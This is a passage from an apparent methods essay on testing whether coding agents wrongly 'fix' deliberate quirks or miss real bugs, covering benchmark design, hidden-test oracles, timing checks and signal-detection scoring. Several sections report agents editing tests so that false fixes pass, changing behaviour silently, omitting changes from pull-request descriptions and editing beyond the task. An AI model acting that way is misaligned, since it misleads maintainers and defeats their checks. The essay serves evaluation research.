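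Changing the prompt may be simpler. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, an earlier version of the study, Jin and Chen (2025) replaced the request for a fix with a request to describe what the program should do, describe what it does, and compare the two. GPT-4o then accepted 85.4% of correct HumanEval programs, up from 52.4% with the yes-or-no prompt and 11.0% with the prompt asking for an explanation and a fix. They tested only correct programs, so the new prompt may also have made the model accept more bugs.

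### Agents that keep too much

Agents sometimes edit code needlessly, but some developers have the opposite complaint, that agents treat everything they find as deliberate. *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, a blog post by subjunct, describes agents that add a fallback to support an old version of a feature when the user wrote that version yesterday and is trying to replace it. The title refers to Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence before learning why it is there. An agent usually has no memory of why anything is there, so if it follows this principle without looking for the reason, unnecessary restrictions pile up. This is one developer's impression, but two benchmarks support it.

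*RepoClean* tests the removal of obsolete code in 200 tasks from 34 Python projects. The researchers took code that developers had deleted from a project and put it back into a recent version, where it made tests fail. The average task has 257 obsolete lines across about 16 files. The researchers told the agents that remnants of an older version were present and asked them to remove these while preserving everything the project still needed. The agents could not see the final tests or the project's history.

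The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, resolved 23% of the tasks and deleted an average of 76.2% of the obsolete lines. The agents also broke code that had worked. The researchers could detect this in 113 tasks, where some of the final tests passed before the agent started. Across the seven models, new failures appeared in 115 of the 791 runs on those tasks (14.5%), and in 72 of the 115 the agent had also repaired something.

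Both errors can be hard for the agent to notice. In a task from Jedi, a library that analyses Python code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept an obsolete method for saving an object's state and wrote a new method to go with it. In a task from explainshell, a tool that explains commands, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the program still needed, then wrote a test to check that the method was gone. That test passed, but one of the hidden tests failed because it called the missing method.

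The researchers also replaced the clean-up request with a general one, which said that the repository was not working correctly and asked the agent to fix it. They did this for three models on a subset of 40 tasks, leaving the code unchanged:

| Model | Obsolete lines deleted, clean-up request | Obsolete lines deleted, general repair request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% |
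| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% |

Agents left most of the obsolete code in place when they were not explicitly asked to clean it up. A low false-fix rate on a repair task could partly reflect the same tendency not to remove code. RepoClean contains no deliberately odd code, so it is not known whether a clean-up request would lead agents to wrongly "fix" more quirks.

Agents seem to have trouble deleting code even when a repair requires it. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026), models edited the right file for over 92% of the lines they should have deleted, but removed only 44.6% to 51.6% of those lines. Adding 12,800 deletion examples to a small model's training data reduced its tendency to keep unwanted code by 13.9 percentage points on the paper's test. Such training might also make a model more likely to delete quirks, so evaluators would need to repeat a false-fix test afterward.

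A clean-up task therefore needs obsolete code as well as quirks. Alongside the half-second pause that the bank requires, evaluators could plant an identical pause for another bank, which the company stopped using last year according to a document in the repository. The agent should remove the obsolete pause and keep the required one.

### How many bugs to plant

An agent that never edits would get a perfect score on a repository that contained only quirks. If evaluators scored the share of correct decisions, that agent would still get 95% with 19 quirks and one bug, and 50% with equal numbers of each. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting the false-fix rate and the miss rate separately, but with one bug, the miss rate in any run can only be 0% or 100%.

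Equal numbers of quirks and bugs are a good default, and two copies of the repository make them easy to arrange. Suppose evaluators choose eight sites with odd-looking code. In one copy, they write requirements that make the first four sites quirks and the other four bugs, and in the other copy they do the reverse. Every site then serves once as a quirk and once as a bug, with the same odd code both times.

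Eight suspicious sites in a few hundred lines would look like a trap. Huryn planted 45 bugs in about 28,000 lines of one codebase and 60 in about 60,000 lines of the other, or one for every 620 to 1,000 lines. At that density, eight sites need 5,000 to 8,000 lines. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine-learning projects, has levels with one, five and ten bugs per repository. For its hardest level, it roughly doubled the size of each repository before planting 23 to 60 bugs.

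Planting too many items can also keep the agent from reaching some of them. In RepoClean, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B hit the 60-minute limit in more than half of their unresolved runs. Quirks and bugs that remain because the agent ran out of time are not evidence of how well it can tell them apart.

### Matching the bugs to the quirks

If the bugs and quirks differ in how wrong they look, the scores can be misleading. Suppose an agent never reads the contract, and changes 80% of the lines that look very odd but only 10% of those that look slightly odd. If all the bugs look very odd and all the quirks look slightly odd, it repairs 80% of the bugs and breaks 10% of the quirks, so its judgement looks excellent. If the quirks look very odd and the bugs slightly odd, it repairs 10% of the bugs and breaks 80% of the quirks. If both look very odd, it changes 80% of each, which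 correctly shows that it can't tell them apart.

Using the same code for both, as in the eight-site design, removes this problem. Where that isn't possible, the reviewers who rate how suspicious the quirks look should also rate the bugs, without knowing which is which. Bugs from other benchmarks may be a poor match. *Benchmarking AI Agents on Property-Based Bug Discovery* reports that each of the 365 bugs planted in PBT-Bench survives a ten-minute code review and passes all existing tests. Such bugs would be far too inconspicuous to compare with quirks that the evaluators chose because they look wrong.

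The evidence about the quirks and the bugs should be equally easy to find. If the late-fee rule is on the first page of the contract and the reminder policy is in an old commit message, the agent may get the fee right and miss the scheduler bug for reasons unrelated to its willingness to edit. The tempting changes to quirks and the fixes for bugs should also involve the same kinds of edits. Models often fail to delete lines, so if every tempting change to a quirk were a deletion and every bug needed an addition, an agent would look more discerning than it is.

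Evaluators should also try the items on a few agents they don't plan to test. Huryn's benchmark has 105 bugs, including 29 that none of 43 models has ever repaired. Such items add cost without separating one agent from another. If a bug proves impossibly hard, evaluators should discard both it and the matching quirk to keep the two sets equal.

*WitnessGym* (2026) gives useful rules for an agent that inserts bugs. Each change must be small, realistic and in the repository's own style. It must not touch tests, build files or the way other code calls the function, and it must make a specified command fail. BuggyMLE also requires that undoing all the planted bugs restore the program's original score. Many of BuggyMLE's bugs come with a comment that justifies the faulty code. Evaluators who borrow its method should remove these comments or count them as false markers.

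*BugPilot* (2025) found that bugs an agent plants on purpose are typically far simpler than real ones. It got harder bugs by asking an agent to add a feature and keeping the cases in which the agent accidentally broke something. Most of Huryn's bugs are real ones that he restored by undoing fixes by the projects' developers. Bugs like these have no matching quirk, but evaluators can include a few and report them separately to check whether an agent that leaves quirks alone can also make difficult repairs.

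Some tests of code scanners, which report security flaws without repairing them, already mix real flaws with decoys. In *Proof, Not Promises*, the payments company Block describes one such test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scanned a program with 34 known flaws under three prompts. The model found 29 flaws with each of two prompts, but raised three false alarms with one and ten with the other. A test that counted only the flaws found would have rated those two prompts equal. Block also keeps the list of flaws and decoys outside the code that the scanner reads. A test with quirks needs the same precaution, because an agent that can search the repository would otherwise find the answers.

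If every copy of the repository has equal numbers of quirks and bugs, evaluators can't tell whether the mix affects the agent's behavior. An agent that finds a documented reason for the first three oddities it checks may assume the rest are deliberate too, and an agent that finds three bugs may become more willing to edit. Evaluators can measure this by preparing some copies with two quirks and six bugs and others with six quirks and two bugs. If the false-fix rate for the same site changes with the mix, evaluators can't use a rate from an evenly mixed repository to predict what the agent will do in a project where nearly every oddity is a bug.

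## Deciding from the agent's output whether a quirk was changed

When an agent finishes, the evaluators have the edited repository, a log of the agent's actions and its final message. The oracle has to determine from these whether the late fee still comes to four days for the March invoice. A text comparison would flag harmless rewrites, and excess edit distance would barely increase if the agent deleted a "+ 1". A dependable oracle combines several checks. Hidden tests settle most cases, a structural comparison shows where the agent changed the code, special checks cover properties such as timing, and reviewers decide the remaining cases.

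### Hidden tests

Hidden tests check the behaviour that the quirk's requirement calls for, and the agent never sees them. For an invoice due on 10 March, the late-fee tests could expect these results:

| Paid on | Days charged |
|---|---|
| 10 March | 0 |
| 11 March | 2 |
| 13 March | 4 |
| 2 April | 24 |

Testing a single payment date is not enough. Suppose an agent replaces the whole calculation with `max(0, (paid - due).days + 1)`. The March invoice still comes to four days, but a customer who pays on the due date now owes a fee for one day. The agent has kept the quirk, because the due date still counts for late payments. Evaluators should record the fee for on-time payment as a separate fault.

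Evaluators can test many more dates by running the old and new code on the same random inputs and comparing the results, which is called differential fuzzing. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs, then ran each rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites gave a different result for at least one input. Of these 933 faulty rewrites, 202 had passed the programs' existing tests. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o, so current models may make fewer mistakes, but the existing tests still have the same gaps.

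The hidden tests also have to work after the agent renames things. If a test calls `late_days` and the agent has renamed that function `days_overdue`, the test crashes without showing whether the fee changed. The test should instead call something the agent has no reason to alter, such as the command that produces the month's invoices. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) automates this approach for Java. The tool finds unchanged code that calls the edited code, has a language model write additional callers, and runs the same tests through these callers on both versions. Among 183 real commits (recorded changes to a project), it detected 53 of the 95 that changed behaviour and raised no false alarms. Evaluators who planted a quirk should miss fewer changes, because they already know which behaviour to test.

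### Following code that has moved

Evaluators can see whether the agent edited the quirk itself by comparing the program's syntax trees before and after a run. A syntax tree represents a program as nested parts, such as a function that contains a sum, and ignores spacing and line breaks. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), which tracks how agents restructure Java code over several turns, makes this kind of comparison and counts a method as touched only if its normalised text has changed.

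Code is harder to match between versions when the agent moves it. Ordinary comparison tools report only added and deleted lines. *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, 2024) explains that most earlier tree-based tools compare one pair of files at a time and allow each piece of code only one counterpart. These tools therefore lose track of code when a programmer moves a calculation to another file or merges two copies into one. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis first identify such changes with the program RefactoringMiner, then use them to match the two trees. On 988 commits, this method was considerably more accurate than earlier tools, especially for restructured code.

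A tree comparison can show where to look, but it should not decide whether a quirk was changed, because a changed tree may be a harmless rewrite and an unchanged function may return a different result if its inputs change. Ayub and colleagues also tried PurityChecker, which uses syntax alone to determine whether a commit preserves behaviour. It returned no result for 65% of the commits because it recognises only nine kinds of restructuring.

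Syntax tree and file comparisons are better suited to detecting edits outside the task. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find "boundary violations". Tree comparisons show whether an agent changed a function's inputs, its description or the code around it, and file comparisons show whether the agent created, updated or deleted files without being asked. In the billing repository, these checks would show that an agent had edited the fee code when the user asked only about reminders. They would not show whether the edit was harmful, and they are less useful when the user asks the agent to fix every bug, because the task then covers the whole repository.

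### Timing and other special properties

The running time of `same_token` must not reveal how much of a guess is right, so evaluators have to time it. A tool called dudect, as *DALC-CT* (2026) describes it, runs the code many times and applies Welch's t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the random variation in the measurements:

t = (m₁ − m₂) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average time, s the standard deviation and n the number of runs. For the token check, the first group could be guesses that are wrong only in the last character, and the second could be guesses that are already wrong in the first character. Suppose the averages are 105 and 100 nanoseconds, and each group has 10,000 runs and a standard deviation of 50 nanoseconds. Then t is about 7, far more than chance would normally produce, so the running time probably depends on how much of the guess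 is right.

Measurement noise limits how much such a test can guarantee. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) adds that the test can't locate a leak, which may come from the measuring equipment. Evaluators can guard against this by timing the original code the same way on the same machine. If the original also appears to leak, the result isn't evidence that the agent caused the leak. With compiled languages, evaluators should time the compiled program, because compilers can remove the code's constant-time behavior.

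Other properties need simpler checks. For the half-second pause, a simulated bank can record when each payment arrives and report a failure if more than two arrive in one second. An agent could then replace the pause with a better way of limiting payments and still pass. For `truncated.json`, the check confirms that the program's file reader still rejects the file.

### Reviewing the remaining cases

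Some runs need a reviewer, for example because the agent rewrote so much that the hidden tests no longer run. Language models can do some of this work, but they raise false alarms. When Ayub and colleagues had three models read 183 commits without running any code, the models detected 77% to 92% of the behaviour changes, but 16% to 19% of the commits they flagged had preserved behaviour. People also found the task difficult. Three of the researchers first labelled the commits independently, then had to discuss 41 of them.

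Narrow questions make reviews more reliable. In SWE-MISBEHAVIOR, the best model judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 92.5% of cases on whether an agent had made unnecessary changes to its environment, but in only 72.0% on whether it had completed its task. A reviewer checking the late fee should therefore be given the contract and the new code, and asked how many days of late fees the code charges on a particular invoice. The reviewer should not know which agent wrote the code.

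### Hard cases on the late fee

Suppose an agent moves the calculation to a new file and gives the "+ 1" a name:

```python
DUE_DATE_COUNTS = 1

def days_charged(due, paid):
    return (paid - due).days + DUE_DATE_COUNTS
```

The tree comparison shows a change, but the invoice still comes to four days, so this is not a false fix. If the agent also makes the reminder scheduler use `days_charged`, reminders still go out a day early. In that case, the oracle should record that the agent kept the quirk but missed the bug.

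In another run, the agent leaves the calculation alone but deletes the comment "intentional: due date is the first late day". The fee is still correct, so this is not a false fix either. But the next agent to read the code will have less evidence that the "+ 1" is deliberate, so evaluators should report how often agents remove markers. They have to search the text for removed markers, because syntax trees usually leave out comments. Agents do change explanations they were supposed to keep. When Do and colleagues asked agents to write a function's missing code, OpenHands running GPT-5 altered the function's existing description in 59.3% of tasks, while Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2.2%.

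An agent can also leave the function untouched and cancel its effect elsewhere:

```python
fee = daily_rate * (late_days(due, paid) - 1)
```

This is a false fix because the customer now pays for three days. A test that calls `late_days` directly still gets four, and the tree comparison shows no change to that function. Only a test of the finished invoice exposes the error. If the monthly statement calculates the fee separately, that statement needs its own test.

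Finally, the agent may change the expected result in the project's late-fee test from four to three. If it also deletes the "+ 1", the project's tests pass despite the false fix. Evaluators should therefore restore the original tests and test settings before scoring. If the agent changed only the test, customers still pay the correct fee, so there is no false fix. But the altered test fails on correct code and may lead somebody to "repair" that code, so the change to the test should be counted as a damaged marker.

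Some scoring rules would not count either the deleted comment or the altered test as a change. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) asked Claude Code to review five correct pull requests and counted the code as "left alone" if the agent changed only tests or comments. Even under this rule, Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited the code in all 25 of its runs without outside help.

### Comparing the result with the untouched original

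A failed hidden test shows a fault in the final code, but the fault may have been there before the agent started, so evaluators need to run the same test on the untouched repository. *When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (Mahmud, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this comparison can reveal.

Researchers asked five models to update 100 files to version 8.3 of the programming language PHP. The files came from WordPress 4.0, a 2014 version of a program for running websites. The prompt told the models to preserve what the code did. Each model saw one complete file at a time, without the rest of the project, and could not run anything. For comparison, the researchers kept the original files and made a second set of updates with Rector, a tool that follows fixed rules.

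One researcher wrote 630 hidden checks from the WordPress documentation and the original code before looking at any rewritten file. A second reviewed them without access to the rewritten files. Of the checks, 109 tested whether a file loaded and ran, 441 tested its outputs or effects, and 80 were sensitive to details of the implementation. A file counted as compatible if it passed all its checks under PHP 8.3:

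| Version | Compatible files | Working files broken | Faulty files repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched originals | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| Rector | 82 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59 | 32 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 58 | 33 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 38 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 40 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 51 | 1 |

Every model returned fewer working files than it received. A score for modernisation alone would have hidden this. Rector's rules found 511 outdated constructs in the original files, and Gemini 2.5 Pro removed 72.8% of them, the most of any model. But only 37 of the 511 had to change for the code to work under PHP 8.3. Another 85 triggered warnings, and 389 were still valid. Of the 73 working files that needed no change, the models broke between 36% and 60%, while Rector broke 8%.

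Edit size was a weak predictor of whether a file would break. The models broke 50% of the previously working files with the larger share of changed lines and 43% of those with the smaller share. Many failures came from added type declarations, which state what kind of value a function accepts or returns. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the special method `__set()` a type declaration that PHP does not allow, so the file no longer loaded and failed all nine of its checks.

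If the billing program won't start, every quirk test fails, even though the "+ 1" may still be there. Evaluators should first check that the program loads, and count one that doesn't as broken instead of recording a false fix for every quirk in it. Syntax checks can't replace the behavioural tests, however. When Mahmud and colleagues restored the original version of every file that failed PHP's own syntax check, the best model still had only 69 compatible files.

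One of the failures closely resembles a false fix. A WordPress function returned an error object when it received an unsupported option, and the calling code depended on that object. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the function throw an exception instead, which is the more modern style. Nothing in the file indicated that the old behaviour mattered.

The original code is not always the right standard, though. In one original file, a function that splits a web address into its parts lost the host name under PHP 8.3. The hidden check expected the documented result, so Rector got credit for repairing the function. Evaluators of quirks should likewise take the expected fee from the contract and use the original code to check behaviour that the contract doesn't cover.

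These results come from models from 2025 or earlier, which had one attempt per file and could not run the code. The researchers also chose files with many outdated constructs. Current agents can test their work and would probably break fewer files, but the scoring method works equally well for them.

### Five outcomes for a quirk

Whether the fee survived is only part of the result. An agent that keeps the "+ 1" may have overlooked it, or may have noticed it and told the user. An agent that deletes it may announce the change or hide it among others. Evaluators can distinguish five outcomes:

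| Outcome | What happens to the late fee | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | It stays at four days, and the agent doesn't mention it | No false fix | No false fix |
| Reported | It stays at four days, and the final message points out the odd "+ 1" | No false fix | No false fix |
| Asked about | The agent asks whether the due date counts, and leaves the code alone unless the answer calls for a change | No false fix | No false fix |
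| Changed and disclosed | It falls to three days, and the final message states this | False fix | No false fix |
| Changed silently | It falls to three days, and the final message doesn't make this clear | False fix | False fix |

Suppose an agent changes the fee in 25 of 100 runs and discloses the change in 15 of those 25. Its false-fix rate is 25% under the strict rule and 10% under the lenient one. The strict rate should be the main result, because the customer pays the wrong fee even when the agent discloses the change. The lenient rate estimates how many errors would remain if somebody read every message and rejected every wrong change disclosed there.

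Hidden tests can't separate all five outcomes. In one small experiment, agents had to add an "expedite" priority to a program whose returns and warehouse queues share a function for interpreting priorities. When the request and the project's policy made clear whether the new priority applied only to returns or to both queues, all 18 runs made the change in the right place. When nothing made this clear, five of nine runs asked and stopped. The other four changed the code without asking, two for returns only and two for both queues, and all four passed every available test. The tests could check only that the existing priorities still worked, because a test of the new priority would have revealed where it belonged. The experiment used one scenario and three agent set-ups, too few to estimate reliably how often agents ask in general, but it shows that evaluators must also read the logs and messages.

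Scoring also requires a rule for what counts as disclosure. "Late fees now exclude the due date" tells the maintainer what changed, while "fixed date handling" does not. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by agents with the code and found a serious mismatch in 1.7%. Of 432 partial or complete mismatches classified by hand, 22.0% left out significant changes. Among pull requests that restructured code, this was the most common problem, at 40.5%. The 1.7% can't be used to estimate how often agents would fail to mention a deleted "+ 1", because the automatic score was based on broad signs such as the length of the description and the types of file it mentioned.

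### Measuring the oracle's own errors

Evaluators can test the oracle before running any agents. They write several harmless rewrites of the late-fee code and several false fixes, including the hard cases above, and check that the oracle classifies each one correctly. Agents will still make edits nobody foresaw, so evaluators should also review a random sample of real runs.

*SWE-Duel* provides a model for such a review. In its tournament, 158 attempted repairs passed every test except the hidden test for the planted bug. Two researchers checked a random sample of 50, comparing each repair with the description of the bug, the hidden test and the agent's explanation. Three of the 50 were legitimate, so an estimated 6.0% of the rejections were wrong (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 16.2%). All three came from two overly specific tests. One was the test for the invalid login token, and the other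 required an option to repeat a check belonging to another option. A late-fee test would be too specific in the same way if it required the function to keep the name `late_days`.

The 6.0% is the share of rejected repairs that were legitimate, so it doesn't measure how often the test rejects legitimate repairs. At that rate, about nine of the 158 rejections would be wrong. Another 1,037 repairs passed, and if all of them were legitimate, the test rejected less than 1% of legitimate repairs. The researchers reviewed only rejections, so they did not check whether the repairs that passed were legitimate.

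Wynter's study shows why evaluators should also check the work that a scorer accepts. Its scorer inspected the final files without running them, and accepted 851 repairs of planted defects. Wynter then tried to build these repairs and checked them for missing features, and 75 failed. Fifty did not compile, 21 had removed the behaviour that the pull request was meant to add, and four contained only placeholder code. The scorer had agreed with a commercial checker from Wynter's company in 94.8% of 748 runs, but the comparison covered only whether the defect was gone, so the two could agree even when an agent had deleted the feature along with the defect.

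For false fixes, the review should therefore include both runs in which the oracle found one and runs in which it did not. Suppose the oracle reports 40 false fixes in 200 runs, a rate of 20%. Reviewers check all 40 and confirm 34. They also check 50 of the other 160 and find three that the oracle missed, which suggests about 9.6 among all 160. The corrected estimate is

(34 + 9.6) ÷ 200 = 21.8%.

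The two kinds of error nearly cancel here, but may not for every agent. An agent that often restructures code will trigger more false alarms from overly specific tests, while tests that check only the function will miss more of the errors made by an agent that changes callers. Evaluators should therefore draw a separate sample for each agent they compare.

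## Scoring false fixes against missed bugs

Once the oracle has classified every quirk and bug, evaluators need a score. Suppose a repository contains 50 planted bugs and 50 quirks. An agent edits 40 of the bugs, repairs 30 of those correctly, and makes false fixes to five quirks. Four rates describe its work:

| Rate | Definition | This agent |
|---|---|---|
| Edit rate on bugs (H) | Bugs whose faulty behaviour the agent changed ÷ planted bugs | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |
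| False-fix rate (F) | Quirks it wrongly changed ÷ quirks it could have changed | 5 ÷ 50 = 10% |
| Miss rate | Bugs still present at the end ÷ planted bugs | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% |
| Precision | Edited bugs ÷ (edited bugs + false fixes) | 40 ÷ 45 = 89% |

H depends only on the agent's decision to edit, while the miss rate also depends on whether its repairs work. This agent left ten bugs alone and botched ten repairs:

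miss rate = 1 − H × (share of edited bugs repaired correctly) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.4.

When Gloaguen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the bug report for partly repaired code, it changed nothing in 70.7% of tasks and made edits that did not work in another 20.6%. Better patch-writing would help only with the failed edits.

H and F need the same standard for what counts as an edit. Any change to the day the reminder goes out counts towards H, even if the new day is wrong, and any change to the late fee that the contract forbids counts towards F. Evaluators comparing H with F should also use the same rule to decide which bugs and which quirks the agent had a chance to change.

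An agent can also change buggy code by luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests language models that approve or reject recommendations. It separately counts "right-reason hits", in which the model rejects a wrong recommendation and names the criterion that the recommendation violates. For the scheduler, the agent would score a right-reason hit if it edited the code and explained that the reminder goes out a day early.

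### Precision depends on the mix

Precision is the easiest of the four rates to misread, because it depends on how many bugs and quirks the evaluators planted:

precision = (bugs × H) ÷ (bugs × H + quirks × F).

An agent with H at 80% and F at 10% has a precision of 89% on 50 bugs and 50 quirks. On 10 bugs and 200 quirks, the same agent edits eight bugs and breaks 20 quirks, so its precision falls to 29% even though H and F are unchanged. Evaluators should therefore report H and F, and give precision only for a stated mix of bugs and quirks.

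*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* measures both kinds of error in AI reviewers. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches that other agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels classified 55 as wrong. At medium effort, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected two of the 35 correct ones. At these rates, 90.9% of the patches it accepts would be correct if one in six incoming patches were wrong, and 66.6% if half were wrong.

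Precision in this sense covers only the planted items, so it avoids the problem that an incomplete list of bugs caused in *PROBE*.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Two agents are hard to compare when one has both a higher H and a higher F, meaning that it repairs more bugs but also breaks more quirks. That agent may judge code differently, or it may be more willing to edit. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these possibilities.

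The theory treats each odd construct as producing some amount of suspicion in the agent. These amounts follow one bell curve for quirks and another, with a higher mean, for bugs. The agent edits whenever its suspicion exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the means of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the means.

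Evaluators calculate these from H and F using a function called z. It converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

If the midpoint between the curves is zero, the quirks are centred on −d′/2 and the bugs on +d′/2. H is the share of the bug curve above the threshold c, and F is the share of the quirk curve above it. Therefore

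z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the sensitivity, and adding them gives the criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2.

For the agent above, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Its d′ is 2.12 and its c is 0.22, so it is slightly cautious. An agent with the same sensitivity but another threshold would get quite different rates:

| Criterion (c) | Bugs edited (H) | Quirks broken (F) |
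|---|---|---|
| −1.26 | 99% | 58% |
| 0 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.22 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 52% | 2% |

The first row uses rates from *Beyond Accuracy*, where a model rejected 99% of wrong recommendations and 58% of correct ones. On hit rate alone, the model looks far better than the 80% agent, but the two have the same d′.

When the repository contains no evidence about which oddities are deliberate, H equals F for matched items and d′ is zero. In the invented test with false "intentional" comments, the agent that mostly follows the label has H fall from 80% to 20% and F from 30% to 5%, so c rises from −0.16 to 1.24 and d′ falls from 1.37 to 0.80. For the agent that checks the contract, H is still 78% and F falls to 5%, so d′ rises to 2.42.

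### What moves each measure

Models with similar accuracy can need opposite corrections. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two models on a benchmark that tests how well models decide whether to call a tool. Their balanced accuracy, the average of H and 1 − F, was 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

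The researchers also changed the criterion directly. They added a direction associated with acting to a model's internal activations as it ran, then trained the model to imitate this altered version of itself. The trained models acted more readily, with no significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose for models that had been too cautious and fell for those that had been too ready to act. Lowering a coding agent's general readiness to edit could likewise help or hurt, depending on how ready it was to begin with.

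Dong and colleagues warn that on a benchmark with only right and wrong answers, the value of c depends on which examples the benchmark contains. An agent with a c of 0.9 in one repository isn't necessarily more cautious than an agent with a c of 0.5 in another, because the first agent's repository may have less conspicuous bugs. Evaluators should compare values of c only when the agents were tested on the same items.

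Context can shift a model's criterion even when the code stays the same. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were vulnerable, varying only the surrounding information. For instance, they attributed the code to a principal security engineer or a new junior developer, or asked the model to verify that the code met security standards or to identify threats. These changes moved the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by nearly equal amounts, while precision stayed almost flat. Models often switched their verdict from safe to vulnerable without identifying the actual vulnerability, which would show up in a count of the hits that gave the right reason.

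An apparent improvement between model generations can have the same explanation. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) planted contradictions between distant sections of long documents and split each document among five agents, so no agent saw all of it. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning, the share of contradictions missed fell from 94.4% to 73.8%, but false alarms on clean documents rose from 1.0% to 9.4%. The later models had mostly become more willing to report a problem. The criterion fell from 1.86 to 0.96, while d′ was 0.59 for the first model and 0.66 for the last, with lower values in between.

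More effort can change either measure, as the reviews of Django patches show. Here H is the share of wrong patches that the reviewer rejected, and F is the share of correct patches that it rejected. The published results give these counts, and the formulas above give d′ and c:

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches rejected (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
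| Opus 5.5, low | 18 | 2 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 29 | 2 | 1.65 | 0.76 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 30 | 2 | 1.69 | 0.73 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 12 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 20 | 7 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 27 | 4 | 1.18 | 0.61 |

From low to medium effort, Opus caught 11 more wrong patches without rejecting any more correct ones, so its sensitivity (d′) improved. Haiku caught 8 more wrong patches but also rejected 5 more correct ones. Its criterion fell, and its d′ did not improve until high effort. With only 35 correct patches, a few verdicts can change these values a lot.

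The labels add a larger uncertainty. According to a language model that compared the tests with the original bug reports, 32 of the 55 wrong patches failed a test of something the report may not have required, so accepting them could be reasonable. The reviewers' comments partly fit this explanation. Across all three models and effort levels, reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they named the defect that made the patch wrong but decided it did not matter. An agent may similarly notice the scheduler's "+ 1" and leave it, so evaluators should check the log before concluding that the agent overlooked a bug.

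### Costs can reverse the ranking

Sensitivity does not determine which agent a company should use, since a missed bug and a false fix may cost very different amounts. A simple loss adds up both:

loss = (missed bugs × cost of a miss) + (false fixes × cost of a false fix).

Take two agents from the table of criteria, a bold one with H at 80% and F at 10%, and a cautious one with H at 52% and F at 2%. Suppose every edit to a bug repairs it, and the repository has 50 bugs and 50 quirks:

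| Agent | Missed bugs | False fixes | Loss if each error costs $100 | Loss if a false fix costs $500 and a miss $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 5 | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| Cautious | 24 | 1 | $2,500 | $2,900 |

The bold agent makes four more false fixes and misses 14 fewer bugs, so it is the better choice as long as a false fix does less than 3.5 times as much harm as a missed bug. In the billing repository, a false fix might well do more harm than that, because the missed bug annoys a customer with an early reminder, while the false fix sets a wrong fee that loses money on every late payment.

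The mix of bugs and quirks matters as much as the costs. With 10 bugs, 200 quirks and a cost of $100 per error, the bold agent misses two bugs and breaks 20 quirks, for a loss of $2,200. An agent that never edits misses all 10 bugs but loses only $1,000. The cautious agent has an expected loss of $880.

The bell curves also give the best threshold for any mix and costs. At suspicion level x, the bug curve is e^(d′x) times as high as the quirk curve. Editing is worthwhile once that ratio outweighs the greater number or cost of quirks, so the best criterion is

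c = ln[(quirks × cost of a false fix) ÷ (bugs × cost of a miss)] ÷ d′.

With equal numbers and equal costs, this is zero. With 10 bugs, 200 quirks, equal costs and a d′ of 2.12, it is ln(20) ÷ 2.12, or about 1.41. The agent should edit only 36% of the bugs and 0.7% of the quirks, for an expected loss of about $770. When nearly every oddity is deliberate, an agent with this sensitivity does best to leave most real bugs alone or report them for someone else to judge.

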